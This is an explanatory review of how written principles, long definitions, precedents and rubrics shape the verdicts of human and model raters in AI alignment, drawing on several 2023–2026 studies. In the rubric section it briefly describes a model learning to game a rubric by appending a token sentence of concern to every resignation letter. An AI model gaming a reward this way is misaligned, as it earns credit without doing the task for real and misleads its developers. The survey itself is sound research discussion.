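Human review caught the worst failures. The simpler loop, which had no penalty for large edits, turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement for at least one original song or rhyme that teaches positive behaviour. Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but the annotators rejected this revision and accepted only one of that loop's five revisions. Limiting the size of edits is a poor substitute for human review, because adding the word "not" changes four characters and can reverse a rule.

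The annotators compared sentences, however, and two sentences that look alike can still lead to different verdicts. A stricter test would apply both wordings to the same responses and have somebody examine every verdict that changed. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model for labelling online content, used this kind of procedure. A language model paraphrased a moderation policy, an automated tool labelled the same posts under each version, and people reviewed the mismatches. Its developers wanted policies precise enough that a model couldn't rely on general cultural ideas of what seems objectionable. They preferred policies with unusual definitions or unusual lists of protected groups, because a model has to read those to apply them correctly.

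He and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves consistency but "does not guarantee alignment with the rulemaker's intent". The improvement also may not extend to disagreement between models, because they measured the fall in entropy with only one model under 12 strategies. The five models disagreed on the equality rule more than on any other, yet it was among the most stable when one model read it under different strategies. The rules on torture and on freedom of thought showed nearly the opposite pattern. The five models failed to agree on them in only 24% and 21% of scenarios, among the lowest figures for any rule, but the rules were unstable enough under the 12 strategies to qualify for rewriting. The experiment therefore didn't revise the rules that a developer with several judges would most need to fix, and it leaves open whether five models would agree more on the revised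 ones.

The loop also handled one rule at a time, whereas a rater usually has a whole document. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes a related test that keeps the principles fixed and compares several ways of combining them, such as a model judge reading the full text, a majority vote among the principles, or a vote in which the most reliable applicable principle decides. If the methods give different verdicts, the text doesn't specify how to combine the principles, so whoever applies it has to decide, and rewording the individual principles would not fix that.

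### Whether disagreement is a defect

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object to treating disagreement between judges as noise. When models disagree about what benefits humanity, they argue, the rule has left the models to make a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. Rewording the rule until the judges agree makes that choice without anyone taking responsibility for it, and presents the result as a neutral application of the rule. They would be even more troubled if every judge had agreed from the start, because that would suggest only one reading was possible.

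Their best example, the disagreement He and colleagues found in over 85% of scenarios about humanity's benefit, is weaker evidence of rival moral positions than it looks. The scenarios were ordinary chatbot conversations, and judges can disagree over whether a recipe indicates "a desire solely for humanity's benefit" without disagreeing about morality. Some of the disagreement comes only from an awkward sentence, which can be rewritten without losing anything of value.

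The objection is stronger for the word "paternalistic", where both readings have serious defenders. A developer has to choose between them, because the model will either include the warnings or leave them out, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to settle on one interpretation to be useful. Their argument is about who chooses and whether anyone can see the choice. If a developer decides that a paragraph of warnings is too much and writes down why, critics can dispute the reason, but they have no such reason to dispute when an automated loop adopts the same rule because it lowers entropy.

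### Definitions hundreds of lines long

In Berlin and Swanda (2026), *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, people still decide what a principle means, and its text becomes much longer. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco, a technology company that sells filters for detecting harmful conversations and needs reliable labels to train and test them. They call their documents constitutions, but each one defines a single category of content and doesn't tell a model how to behave.

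The definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour such as threats or a sustained campaign. A judge checks these in order and stops if one is missing. The document also contains rulings on borderline cases, worked examples, and an instruction on how readily to flag a conversation when in doubt. Judges label intent (whether the user tried to cause or obtain harm) separately from content (whether harmful material appeared). If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the model refuses, the conversation has intent without content.

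To refine a definition, Berlin and Swanda have models from several companies apply it to real conversations, because models from one family may share biases and agree for that reason. The same concern applies to He and colleagues' panel, where four of the five judges formed two pairs, each from a single family. When the models disagree, an AI system traces the disagreement to a particular passage of the definition and drafts a change, which a person then accepts, modifies or rejects. The entropy loop brought people in only at the end, after the rewriting.

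The researchers tested definitions of harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime on 1,200 WildChat conversations per category. Six models labelled every conversation twice, once from a one-paragraph definition and once from the long one. Disagreement was lower with the long definitions in all 30 comparisons, and for harassment it usually fell a great deal. The reported reduction of "up to 57×" comes from a single comparison, which measured how often GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent. Their disagreement fell from 22.9 conversations per 1,000 to 0.4, but the second number has a margin of error of 0.3, so the true ratio could be far from 57. At the low end, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 and Opus 4.6 over hateful content fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, which is within the margin of error.

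Part of this fall may have the same cause as the fall for the torture rule. The long definitions exclude fiction with no real target and hostility towards an AI system, both of which had triggered the short ones. The long definition of harassment also requires all the required elements to be "unambiguously present" before the judge flags a conversation. Two judges who never flagged anything would agree perfectly, and as few as 16 of the sampled conversations counted as harassment under the long definition. The narrower category is an improvement if Cisco wants those exclusions, but a count of disagreements can't show whether Cisco wants them.

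A comparison with human labels suggests that the definition was too narrow at first. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the first version missed 65% of the cases that annotators had labelled harassment. Most of these were requests to fabricate defamatory claims about named politicians, which the definition left out because of an exclusion meant to protect political criticism. A later version still missed 48%. The labels are an imperfect standard, though, because Berlin and Swanda found that annotators often departed from the document they were supposed to apply.

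The researchers also compared three people with three models, all working from the same long definitions on 392 HarmBench conversations. The models were unanimous more often in every category. For harassment the gap was only about two conversations, but for nonviolent crime the people failed to agree on 301 conversations per 1,000 and the models on 84. Much of that gap seems to come from piracy. The document lists it as a crime, but in about 100 similar cases, such as a request for help downloading a copyrighted film, three of the four annotators didn't flag it. Berlin and Swanda think the annotators followed their intuition that piracy isn't really a crime. They generally attribute such errors to the document being too long for a person to keep in mind, whereas a model receives all of it again for every conversation. A short reminder about piracy might have closed much of the gap without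 replacing the annotators. Cisco is nonetheless moving all its safety categories to definitions of this length and having models do the labelling.

Long documents also create disagreements. Berlin and Swanda hand-checked some of the 191 disagreements that remained between the three strongest models. In most of these, each model cited a different passage of the same document. For example, one user asked how people smoke meth. The definition treats a similar question about pirating software as a request for information, but meth is more serious, and the models split. Berlin and Swanda found that a person could settle such cases only by deciding beforehand how suspicious to be of the user. They had tried to fix this with an instruction on how cautiously to flag, but models interpreted it differently too. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, tended to react to harmful keywords and ignore the exclusions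 that followed.

A detailed definition can also fail to change the verdicts. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested moderation systems on 300 social media posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. Such a word may express solidarity in one post and contempt in another, so members of those communities labelled the posts. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old, and the definitions were far shorter than Cisco's. Reclaimed slurs are also unusually hard to identify by definition, because the answer often depends on who is speaking, which the post may not reveal. Still, a developer who read only the justifications could have concluded that the rewrite had worked, because the models cited the new definitions.

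## Adding example cases and checkable criteria

Raters who accept the same definition of "paternalistic" can still disagree about whether it applies to a paragraph of warnings. A developer can help them without rewording the principle by giving them decided cases to consult, much as judges consult precedents. It can also give them a rubric, a list of criteria to score one at a time. Either way, whoever decides the cases or writes the criteria makes some of the rater's judgments in advance, and that person's opinions can affect the verdicts.

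### Decided cases as precedents

Suppose the developer settles two cases under "show care for the user without being paternalistic". In the original resignation request, the developer prefers response A, the letter alone, because the user has already mentioned the risk. In the second case, the user makes the same request but mentions a work visa and seems not to realise that it depends on the job, so the developer prefers a response that explains this before giving the letter. Verdicts like these, which the people who wrote the principle settle in advance and give reasons for, are called reference readings. Raters can learn from these two to ask whether a warning adds anything the user doesn't know, a test they could not have learned from the word "paternalistic".

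Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, worked out a procedure for using such a stock, which either people or models can follow:

1. Someone collects past cases together with the decisions on them.
2. When a new case arrives, a program retrieves the most similar past cases (15 in the main experiment). It converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats texts with nearby numbers as similar.
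3. The rater marks a retrieved case as a precedent if its circumstances support the same decision in the new case. If a critical fact differs, the rater marks it as not applying, which lawyers call distinguishing a precedent.
4. The program takes the verdict from the decisions in the cases that the rater marked as precedents.

A lawyer would also argue why a similarity or difference between cases matters. Chen and Zhang left out this step to save labour, so their raters only sorted the cases.

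They tested the procedure on two tasks. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 crowdworkers rated how toxic social media posts were on a five-point scale. The crowdworkers came from two groups, people who had been targets of online toxicity and people who had only seen it. Some participants worked from precedents and others from the written rules for the task. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the one the same community or group had made before.

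Precedents raised accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points in four of the five groups, and by 21 to 33 points in the same four when language models did the judging. The gains were not statistically significant in the fifth group, AmItheAsshole, a community where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents helped less there because its moderators are so lenient about doubtful comments.

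After sorting the precedents, the human participants also gave their own final decisions, which didn't have to follow the precedents. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from the rules. People had recognised the relevant precedents well enough for a program to reach the group's decision, but sometimes reached a different one themselves. This suggests that showing raters good examples may not be enough to override their prior opinions. The pattern was different in AmItheAsshole, where the free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions made from the rules, while the binding precedents gave no clear gain.

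Chen and Zhang could not run the same comparison on models because 15 precedents did not fit into one prompt, though they would fit easily today.

The accuracy measure favours precedents because both the precedents and the correct answers came from the same past decisions. If moderators had been removing harmless comments for years, the procedure would help raters keep removing them. That suits a community that wants continuity, but a developer often writes a principle to change a model's behaviour. In that case old decisions are the wrong standard, and the developer would have to settle new cases first.

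### Which similarities count

An embedding groups texts mainly by subject and wording, which may have little to do with the reason for a decision. Suppose a user who has decided to divorce asks for help with the petition and doesn't mention that they have children at home. This resembles the first resignation case because the user has made up their mind, but also the visa case because they may have overlooked a legal consequence. The two precedents support different verdicts.

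*Alignment as Jurisprudence* takes this problem from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observes that any case is like and unlike any other in an infinite number of ways. H. L. A. Hart illustrated it with a father who takes off his hat on entering a church to show his son what to do. The son can't tell from watching which features of the act to copy. A written reason helps because it identifies the feature that decided the case. The developer's reason in the visa case was that the user might not know about the consequence, so a rater can look for the same thing in the divorce request. But a reason is itself a small principle, and raters may also have to interpret it. Philosophers who reason from settled cases, a practice called casuistry, have long faced this problem.

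A developer can also show which features of a case matter by changing one fact at a time. A team at the University of Washington started with legal questions from a Reddit forum and asked legal experts which facts would change the response they preferred. For a question about a mobile game company's legal strategy, it could matter whether many of the players were minors. A language model then generated versions of each question that differed only in such a fact, and the researchers asked members of the public to judge responses to them. If people judge a response differently when the players are adults, then the players' age matters. However, a developer needs many such variations to cover even one principle, and when *Alignment as Jurisprudence* described the project, nobody had yet used the resulting cases to train a model.

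### What makes an example informative

OpenAI's Model Spec already contains worked examples. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as short prompts, usually with one response that follows the Spec and one that doesn't, and often "near an important decision boundary". OpenAI keeps their number small and wants each to bring out a difficult conflict and take a clear stance on it. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The response that follows the Spec gives a plan, and the other says the user must first address the ethical concerns.

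Mowshowitz thinks that many of the examples added in October 2026 miss this aim because they have "overdetermined answers". Several considerations favour the same response, so the examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do when considerations conflict. Mowshowitz made the same complaint about an earlier version, whose examples often came from the "most convenient world".

What Mowshowitz wanted instead were examples from the "least convenient world", which show where the line should be.

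The tobacco example is partly open to this objection. Most readers can see that a list of ethical questions is a poor answer to a request for a business plan, and the example doesn't settle whether a good plan may include a sentence about health. But a rater who disapproves of tobacco companies and would have preferred the ethical questions does learn something from it. For that rater it is a conflict case, where the reference reading and the rater's prior opinion lead to different verdicts.

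How much an example tells raters depends on how well they could have guessed its verdict. If raters who have read only the principle would give the settled verdict with probability $p$, learning it gives them

$$I = -\log_2 p$$

bits of information. A verdict that 95% of raters would have reached anyway is worth 0.07 bits, one that half would have reached is worth 1 bit, and one that only a fifth would have reached is worth 2.3 bits. A developer can estimate $p$ by asking some raters for their verdicts before showing them the answer. A high figure doesn't guarantee a good example, because a mistaken verdict is surprising too. Raters also need to be able to tell which fact decided the case, and OpenAI accordingly tries to leave out irrelevant complications. The two resignation cases do well on this count, since they differ in one fact and have opposite verdicts. Easy examples still have some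 use, because they can demonstrate the tone that a developer wants.

### Turning a principle into a rubric

OpenAI also uses the term "decision rubric" for a list of considerations to balance, such as avoiding irreversible actions and keeping actions in proportion to the task. The rubrics that developers use in training usually go further and produce a number. For each criterion $i$, let $c_i(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be the criterion's weight. The total is then

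$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, c_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here is one way to turn the principle about care and paternalism into a rubric for the resignation request:

| Criterion | Weight | A: letter only | B: warnings and letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a complete letter that the user can send | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Does not warn about a risk the user has already mentioned | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Expresses some concern for how the user will manage | 2 | 0 | 1 |
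| **Total** | **10** | **0.8** | **0.7** |

Response A wins only because the second criterion has a larger weight than the third. If the developer swaps the two weights, B wins by the same margin. The original principle required both care and restraint without ranking them, so the person who chose the weights settled the question that had divided the raters.

The criteria also leave some room for interpretation. The user mentioned having no new job, and B warns about lost income, so a rater has to decide whether these are the same risk. A response could also score full marks by adding "I hope you have some savings to fall back on" to the letter. A model trained on this rubric may learn to attach such a sentence to every resignation letter, whether or not it shows any care.

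### Rubrics as training rewards

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites seven projects from 2025 that use verdicts on separate criteria to train models. Usually, a model judge checks the trained model's response against each criterion, and the combined result is the reward in reinforcement learning. A response that meets four of five criteria earns partial credit. The written criteria stay in use throughout training, and a developer can trace a low score to the criterion that caused it.

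The accuracy of the reward depends on how accurately the judge decides whether a response meets each criterion. To test this kind of judgment, Pan and colleagues assembled 3,486 items, each consisting of an instruction, a response from a real model and one criterion that the response either meets or fails. People had written or checked all the criteria. Four models first judged each response against a whole list of criteria at once, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The four models then looked more closely at each disputed criterion. If they agreed this time, the item went into an easy set. If they still disagreed, two further models reviewed their reasons, and the item went into a hard set if those two agreed.

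Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o, which many researchers had used as a judge, scored 84% on the easy set and 56% on the hard one. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 56%, GPT-5.1 scored 72% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 85%, but it was one of the two models used to decide the hard set's answers. Two people who checked a sample of 160 items agreed with the benchmark's answers 85% of the time, so small differences near the top mean little. Newer models would probably do better.

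Judges did better when they considered one criterion per call than when they received the whole checklist. With written reasoning in both formats, GPT-4.1 rose from 70% with the checklist to 82% with separate calls, and a smaller Qwen model rose from 70% to 77%. Reasoning before the verdict added seven to nine points in either format. Pan and colleagues probably exaggerate the benefit of separate calls, because they included a criterion in the benchmark only if judges had disagreed about it while working through a checklist.

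Separate calls and reasoning also brought different judges' scores closer together. Three judges scored the same responses from one model. Using a checklist without reasoning, their figures for the share of criteria met ranged from 55% (GPT-5.1) to 80% (GPT-4o). With one criterion per call and reasoning, the range narrowed to 62–74%. Each call costs money, so a developer who trains on a long rubric has a reason to use the less accurate checklist format.

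Criteria that were hard to judge included whether a response stayed in its assigned role and whether it met a general standard of quality. The open model gpt-oss-120b was correct 95% of the time when judging the order of items, but only 82% of the time when judging whether a response stayed in its role. Breaking "be caring" into "uses a caring tone" and "shows appropriate concern" gives a developer more criteria, but each is about as vague as the original.

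### When splitting criteria makes grading worse

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. At RAND, an American research organisation, they compared ways of having models grade open-ended work that experts had already scored. In their simplest method, which they call a single rubric, the model receives the full instructions and scoring scale and gives one score in one call. They report that this cut grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points, where error is the average distance from the expert score, adjusted for the length of the scale.

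Every grader in the comparison had the same rubric, so that figure measures how much better the stronger models were at using it, not how much a rubric helps. The 9 points come from a task in which AI agents tried to order DNA from a supplier, and the baseline was GPT-4.1 Nano, a small, cheap model. The reductions of 21 to 25 points come from HarmBench, the set of harmful requests, and the baseline was Prometheus, an older model trained specially for grading.

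Dev and colleagues also compared the single rubric directly with a split version, on HarmBench and on 235 persuasive essays by school pupils. For the split version, OpenAI's o4-mini broke the scoring scale into criteria and subcriteria, and an optimisation program set the weights. These are the average errors, as percentages:

| Judge | Essays, single rubric | Essays, split criteria | HarmBench, single rubric | HarmBench, split criteria |
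|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 12.8 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 25.1 |

Splitting made every judge worse, slightly for GPT-4.1 on the essays and severely for all of them on HarmBench. The HarmBench score counts how many of three people said that a model had carried out a harmful request. That is nearly a yes-or-no question, and adding up nine subcriteria is an awkward way to answer it. The weights may also have contributed. The program chose them using 85 artificial examples that one model wrote and another scored, and Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted those examples too closely.

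The RAND study and RubricEval tested different things. Pan and colleagues tested whether a judge correctly applies each criterion, using criteria that people had already written or checked. Dev and colleagues had a model write the criteria and tested whether the total matched an expert's overall score. A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still produce a total that differs from the expert's score if the criteria leave out something the expert cared about or give it the wrong weight.

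RAND's results on a set of 48 biology questions fit this explanation. Experts had written between one and 22 required items for each question, so nobody had to invent criteria. Checking the items one by one reduced the error of the three weaker judges (from 26% to 16% for Claude 3.5 Haiku) and slightly increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Most of these differences were within the margin of error, and on the DNA task the same method did worse with all five judges. RAND tested no reasoning models, and its judges are now old, so it is safest to compare a split rubric with a single overall score before training on it. A judge that gives both criterion scores and an overall verdict may also reach a verdict that doesn't follow from the scores.

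### Opinions built into the cases and criteria

Suppose the person who writes the resignation rubric thinks it foolish to quit without another job. They might give the criterion about concern a weight of 4 instead of 2, which seems reasonable for a principle that begins with "show care". Response B now scores 0.75 and A scores 0.67. Raters who apply this rubric faithfully will all prefer B, including those who would otherwise have chosen A. Their agreement comes from the text, but the text contains its author's prior opinion about quitting. If a model writes the criteria, the model makes this choice instead. In the RAND study, a person reviewed the generated criteria and weights and changed nothing.

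Whoever assembles a set of cases has similar influence. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that when experts decide which facts to vary, they narrow the possible meanings of a principle before anyone else has judged a case. If the experts vary the user's age and visa status but never whether the user asked for advice, the cases can't show whether asking for advice matters.

It proposes doing without the experts at that stage. Members of the public would choose principles, a model would generate a wide range of situations where they might apply, and the public would decide those cases and explain why. When people who had chosen different principles reached the same verdict, the developer could use it without settling which principle justified it. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. One weakness is that the model may also overlook differences that matter when it generates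 the situations. The public would bring prior opinions too, but this method is meant to collect them.

A simpler check is to have two people who disagree about quitting write separate rubrics from the same principle, and then to score the same responses with both. If the rubrics rank the responses differently, the principle doesn't settle the ranking, which depends on who wrote the rubric. Decided cases are easier to challenge than rubrics, provided that the developer records the reasons. A critic can dispute a recorded claim that the user already knew the risk, but has no reasoning to dispute behind a rubric weight of 4 unless its author wrote some down.

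## What raters should do when principles conflict or give no answer

A rubric fixes the weight of each criterion in advance, but a rater who has only a list of principles must decide what to do when two principles favour different responses or when none favours either. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to measure how much discretion this leaves to raters and how they use it.

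### Consensus, conflict and indifference

The method compares two responses to the same prompt under one principle at a time. For a principle $c$, let $v_c$ be 1 if it favours the second response, −1 if it favours the first and 0 if it favours neither. A rater $a$ also has an overall verdict $v_a$ on the same scale. Multiplying two verdicts gives 1 if they agree, −1 if they are opposed and 0 if either is neutral. Every comparison then falls into one of three groups:

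- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and no principle favours the other one.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different responses, so $v_c v_{c'} = -1$ for some pair.
- **Indifference:** $v_c = 0$ for every principle.

Suppose a developer splits the principle about care and paternalism in two and adds a principle about crime:

| Responses to the resignation request | Show care | Respect the user's decisions | Don't help with crime | Result |
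|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only, or warnings and letter | warnings and letter | letter only | neither | conflict |
| Polite letter, or letter and an insult to the user | polite letter | polite letter | neither | consensus |
| Letter ending "Yours sincerely", or "Best regards" | neither | neither | neither | indifference |

Raters need discretion only when principles conflict or give no answer, and Buyl and colleagues point out that it is hard to reduce both problems at once. New principles guide raters in cases the list didn't cover, but they can also contradict the existing ones. Narrower principles conflict less often because they apply to fewer cases, but this leaves more cases without guidance.

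### Four measures of discretion

Discretion arbitrariness is the share of consensus cases in which a rater chooses the response that the principles oppose:

$$DA(a) = P\big(v_a \text{ opposes the consensus} \mid \text{consensus},\ v_a \neq 0\big)$$

If there is a consensus among the principles on 200 comparisons and the rater picks the other response in 30 of them, the rater goes against the consensus 15% of the time. A rater who tossed a coin would do so about 50% of the time.

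Principle supremacy measures how often a rater sides with one principle when it conflicts with another:

$$PS_{c>c'}(a) = P\big(v_a v_c = 1 \mid v_c v_{c'} = -1,\ v_a \neq 0\big)$$

If care and respect conflict in 40 comparisons and the rater sides with care in 30, the supremacy of care over respect is 0.75 and that of respect over care is 0.25. A principle is absolute for a rater if the rater sides with it in every conflict with every other principle.

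Principle priority summarizes these results as one number $w_c$ for each principle, much as chess ratings summarize game results. A program chooses the numbers so that $\sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$ is as close as possible to the observed supremacies, where $\sigma$ is the function that turns reward model scores into probabilities. If one principle's number is 1.1 higher than another's, its fitted supremacy over the other is 0.75. The fit gives more weight to pairs of principles that conflict more often.

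Discretion discrepancy is the share of principle pairs that two raters rank in opposite orders. It is 0 for identical rankings, about 0.5 on average for random ones, and 1 for reversed ones.

These numbers measure how often a principle wins, but not why. A rater might always put care first when the user seems to be in danger and respect first otherwise. If half the conflicts involve danger, this rater has a supremacy of 0.5, the same as a rater who decides by tossing a coin.

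### What the human raters did

Buyl and colleagues applied the measures to two collections of human ratings that developers use for safety training: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with 2,354 test comparisons, and PKU-SafeRLHF, from a group at Peking University, with 16,422. Neither came with a full list of the principles behind it, so the researchers used 21 statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that involved the public in writing a constitution. Some of the statements conflict, such as one that puts the common good above individual preferences and another that puts individual liberty above collective welfare.

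GPT-4o decided which response each principle favoured, and could answer "neither". The researchers showed it each pair of responses in both orders and dropped the few cases in which the order changed the answer.

The principles conflicted in 15–20% of comparisons. In one such case, a user with no work experience wanted to invent some to get a job as a lawyer. The first response asked whether the résumé was bad because the user hadn't done the things it claimed, and the second offered to help fix it. GPT-4o judged the first response better on the principles of serving the common good and avoiding professional advice, and the second better on being helpful and not being threatening. The human rater chose the first.

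When principles conflicted in the Anthropic data, raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle was absolute. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, as expected in ratings of harmlessness. Buyl and colleagues are troubled that free speech, a fundamental legal right, ranked so low. But under their wording of the principle, an AI system should not censor even potentially harmful content, and these raters were supposed to pick the less harmful response.

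When there was a consensus among the principles, human raters opposed it in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in the Peking data. The Peking raters also judged helpfulness and safety separately, and they opposed the consensus in 20.0% of cases on helpfulness and 14.0% on safety.

### Whether the raters were arbitrary

The human raters had never seen the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely left its crowdworkers to their own intuitions about harm, so "arbitrary" means only that a verdict didn't match those principles. Harvard SEAS's *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden “Alignment Discretion” Shaping AI Behavior*, an announcement from the university where several of the researchers work, says that annotators "often override what the written rules would suggest", which makes it sound as though they had seen the rules. The 28.9% is also close to ordinary disagreement between raters.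 OpenAI's contractors, who had shared instructions, disagreed with one another about 27% of the time, though on different material.

The consensus can be very weak, because one principle out of 21 is enough to create it if the others are neutral. Each principle was neutral in more than half of the comparisons. Suppose GPT-4o mistakenly found a preference 1% of the time when a principle had no bearing on the responses. It would then find at least one preference in about 19% of the comparisons where all 21 principles should have been neutral, and nearly all of these would count as a consensus. A human rater would disagree with that consensus about half the time by chance.

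Some of GPT-4o's published verdicts look mistaken. In one conversation, a user insisted that mentally ill people are unreliable employees. One response asked a short question, and the other made sweeping claims about the risks of hiring people with untreated mental health problems. GPT-4o judged that the principle "be confident in responses" favoured the sweeping claims. But under the full text of that principle, an AI system should never provide information unless it is very confident that the information is valid, which surely favours the question. The two other principles that favoured either response both favoured the question, so the principles conflicted only because of this verdict.

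Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even a single principle can require discretion. Their measure would be more informative if raters had read the principles beforehand and people had agreed on what each one required, because a rater who still opposed the consensus would be departing from a known standard.

### What models learned from the ratings

The researchers also trained reward models on the human ratings, then used the reward models to train two small language models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the percentage of consensus cases in which each judge opposed the consensus, and the percentage of principle pairs that the judge ranked differently from the human raters. For the two small models, the table gives figures before and after training.

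| Judge | Opposed consensus, Anthropic data | Opposed consensus, Peking data | Ranked differently, Anthropic data | Ranked differently, Peking data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Reward model (Llama) | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Reward model (Mistral) | 22.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 66.1 → 67.3 | 48.2 → 50.3 | 69.0 → 71.2 | 51.3 → 51.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.0 → 9.1 | 58.7 → 60.1 | 39.1 → 43.9 | 42.3 → 48.2 |
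| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |

The reward models ranked the principles in nearly the same way as humans did. On the Anthropic data, they opposed the consensus less often than the raters they had learned from. A reward model learns what raters typically prefer and can't easily reproduce one-off slips, so the raters probably opposed the consensus some of the time through carelessness or chance.

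Llama and Mistral hardly moved towards the human pattern. Buyl and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning may not pass human discretion on to a language model, but their test is indirect. Reinforcement learning changes what a model writes, and they tested how models judge pairs of responses from existing datasets. A model could learn to write responses that raters like and still be a poor judge. Even before this training, Llama opposed the consensus on the Anthropic data more often than chance, which looks more like a problem with the question than a sign of different values.

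GPT-4o's tiny figures come from comparing its overall preferences with its own judgements of which response each principle favoured. They are still informative, because the researchers did not show it the principles when they asked which response was better overall. GPT-4o may have learned preferences that match the 21 principles. Or its judgements under each principle may have followed its overall preference between the two responses, in which case the wording of the principles made little difference.

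### Why a list needs a rule for combining its items

Instead of borrowing a list, a developer can try to recover one from the ratings. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with a set of human choices and look for a few principles that would let a model reproduce them:

1. A model sees two responses and the rater's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as preferring the more polite response.
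2. A program groups proposals that are nearly the same.
3. It keeps one proposal from each group at random.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons and votes for the first response, the second response or "not relevant".
5. The program drops principles that rarely apply or that don't help to reproduce the choices, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

A model judge then tries to predict, from the finished list, choices that were not used to create it. To test whether the list had any effect, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in one dataset, so that a judge relying on its usual preferences would do badly. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists. A capable judge can therefore follow principles that contradict its usual preferences, at least some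 of the time. But Findeis and colleagues note that the judge still has to interpret the list, which may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* tests how much depends on that interpretation. The researchers used six models to recover lists of 30 principles from three collections of human preferences. For each list, they compared a model judge's verdicts with those of a majority vote among the principles and a priority vote, in which the applicable principle with the best record decides alone.

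The judge agreed with the majority vote on only 73% of comparisons and with the priority vote on 71%. It matched the human choices 64.5% of the time, slightly more often than the majority vote (60.7%) or the priority vote (60.1%), where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suspect that part of this advantage comes from the judge adding criteria missing from the list and settling conflicts by its own preferences. They conclude that a list of principles is not a complete decision rule.

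That conclusion is sound, but conflicts between principles probably account for only part of the 27% disagreement. On average, a principle applied to about 14% of comparisons, so only about four of the 30 were relevant to a typical comparison. When votes tie, the program picks whichever response is labelled A. If it does the same when no principle applies, it will agree with the judge only about half the time in those cases. Models were also inconsistent from one run to the next. When the same model applied the same principle to the same responses twice, and found it relevant both times, it favoured the same response in 80.5% of cases. Two different models favoured the same response in 72.2%, so most of the disagreement between models would also have occurred between two runs of the same model.

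Better principles narrowed the gap between the judge and the majority vote. The researchers showed a model cases where a weak principle had succeeded and failed, and asked it for a new version. Many of the new versions contain an exception, for example to prefer concrete details unless the user wants something brief. The exception settles the conflict between detail and brevity within the principle. Agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose to 78%, and the two matched human choices almost equally often (65.5% and 64.6%).

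A list of principles recovered from raters' choices may still not give their actual reasons. DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o mini produced different principles from the same dataset. DeepSeek's were about relationships and understanding the user's concern, while GPT-4o mini's were about practical advice and inviting the user to say more. Judges using the two lists matched almost the same share of human choices.

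### A fixed order of priority

If the principles have a fixed order, the rater starts with the highest and goes down the list until one favours a response. The rater chooses that response and ignores the lower principles.

Microsoft has taken this approach in a draft code of conduct for its own models, published on September 14, 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft should guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under the draft, a model that can complete a task only by working around the rules must fail the task.

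Ranking the principles means the rater doesn't have to choose between them, but a strict ranking can have extreme results, because the smallest difference on a higher principle outweighs any difference on a lower one. If care ranks above respect for the user's decisions, the letter with warnings beats the letter alone. A letter with five paragraphs of warnings would also win if the rater thinks they show even slightly more care.

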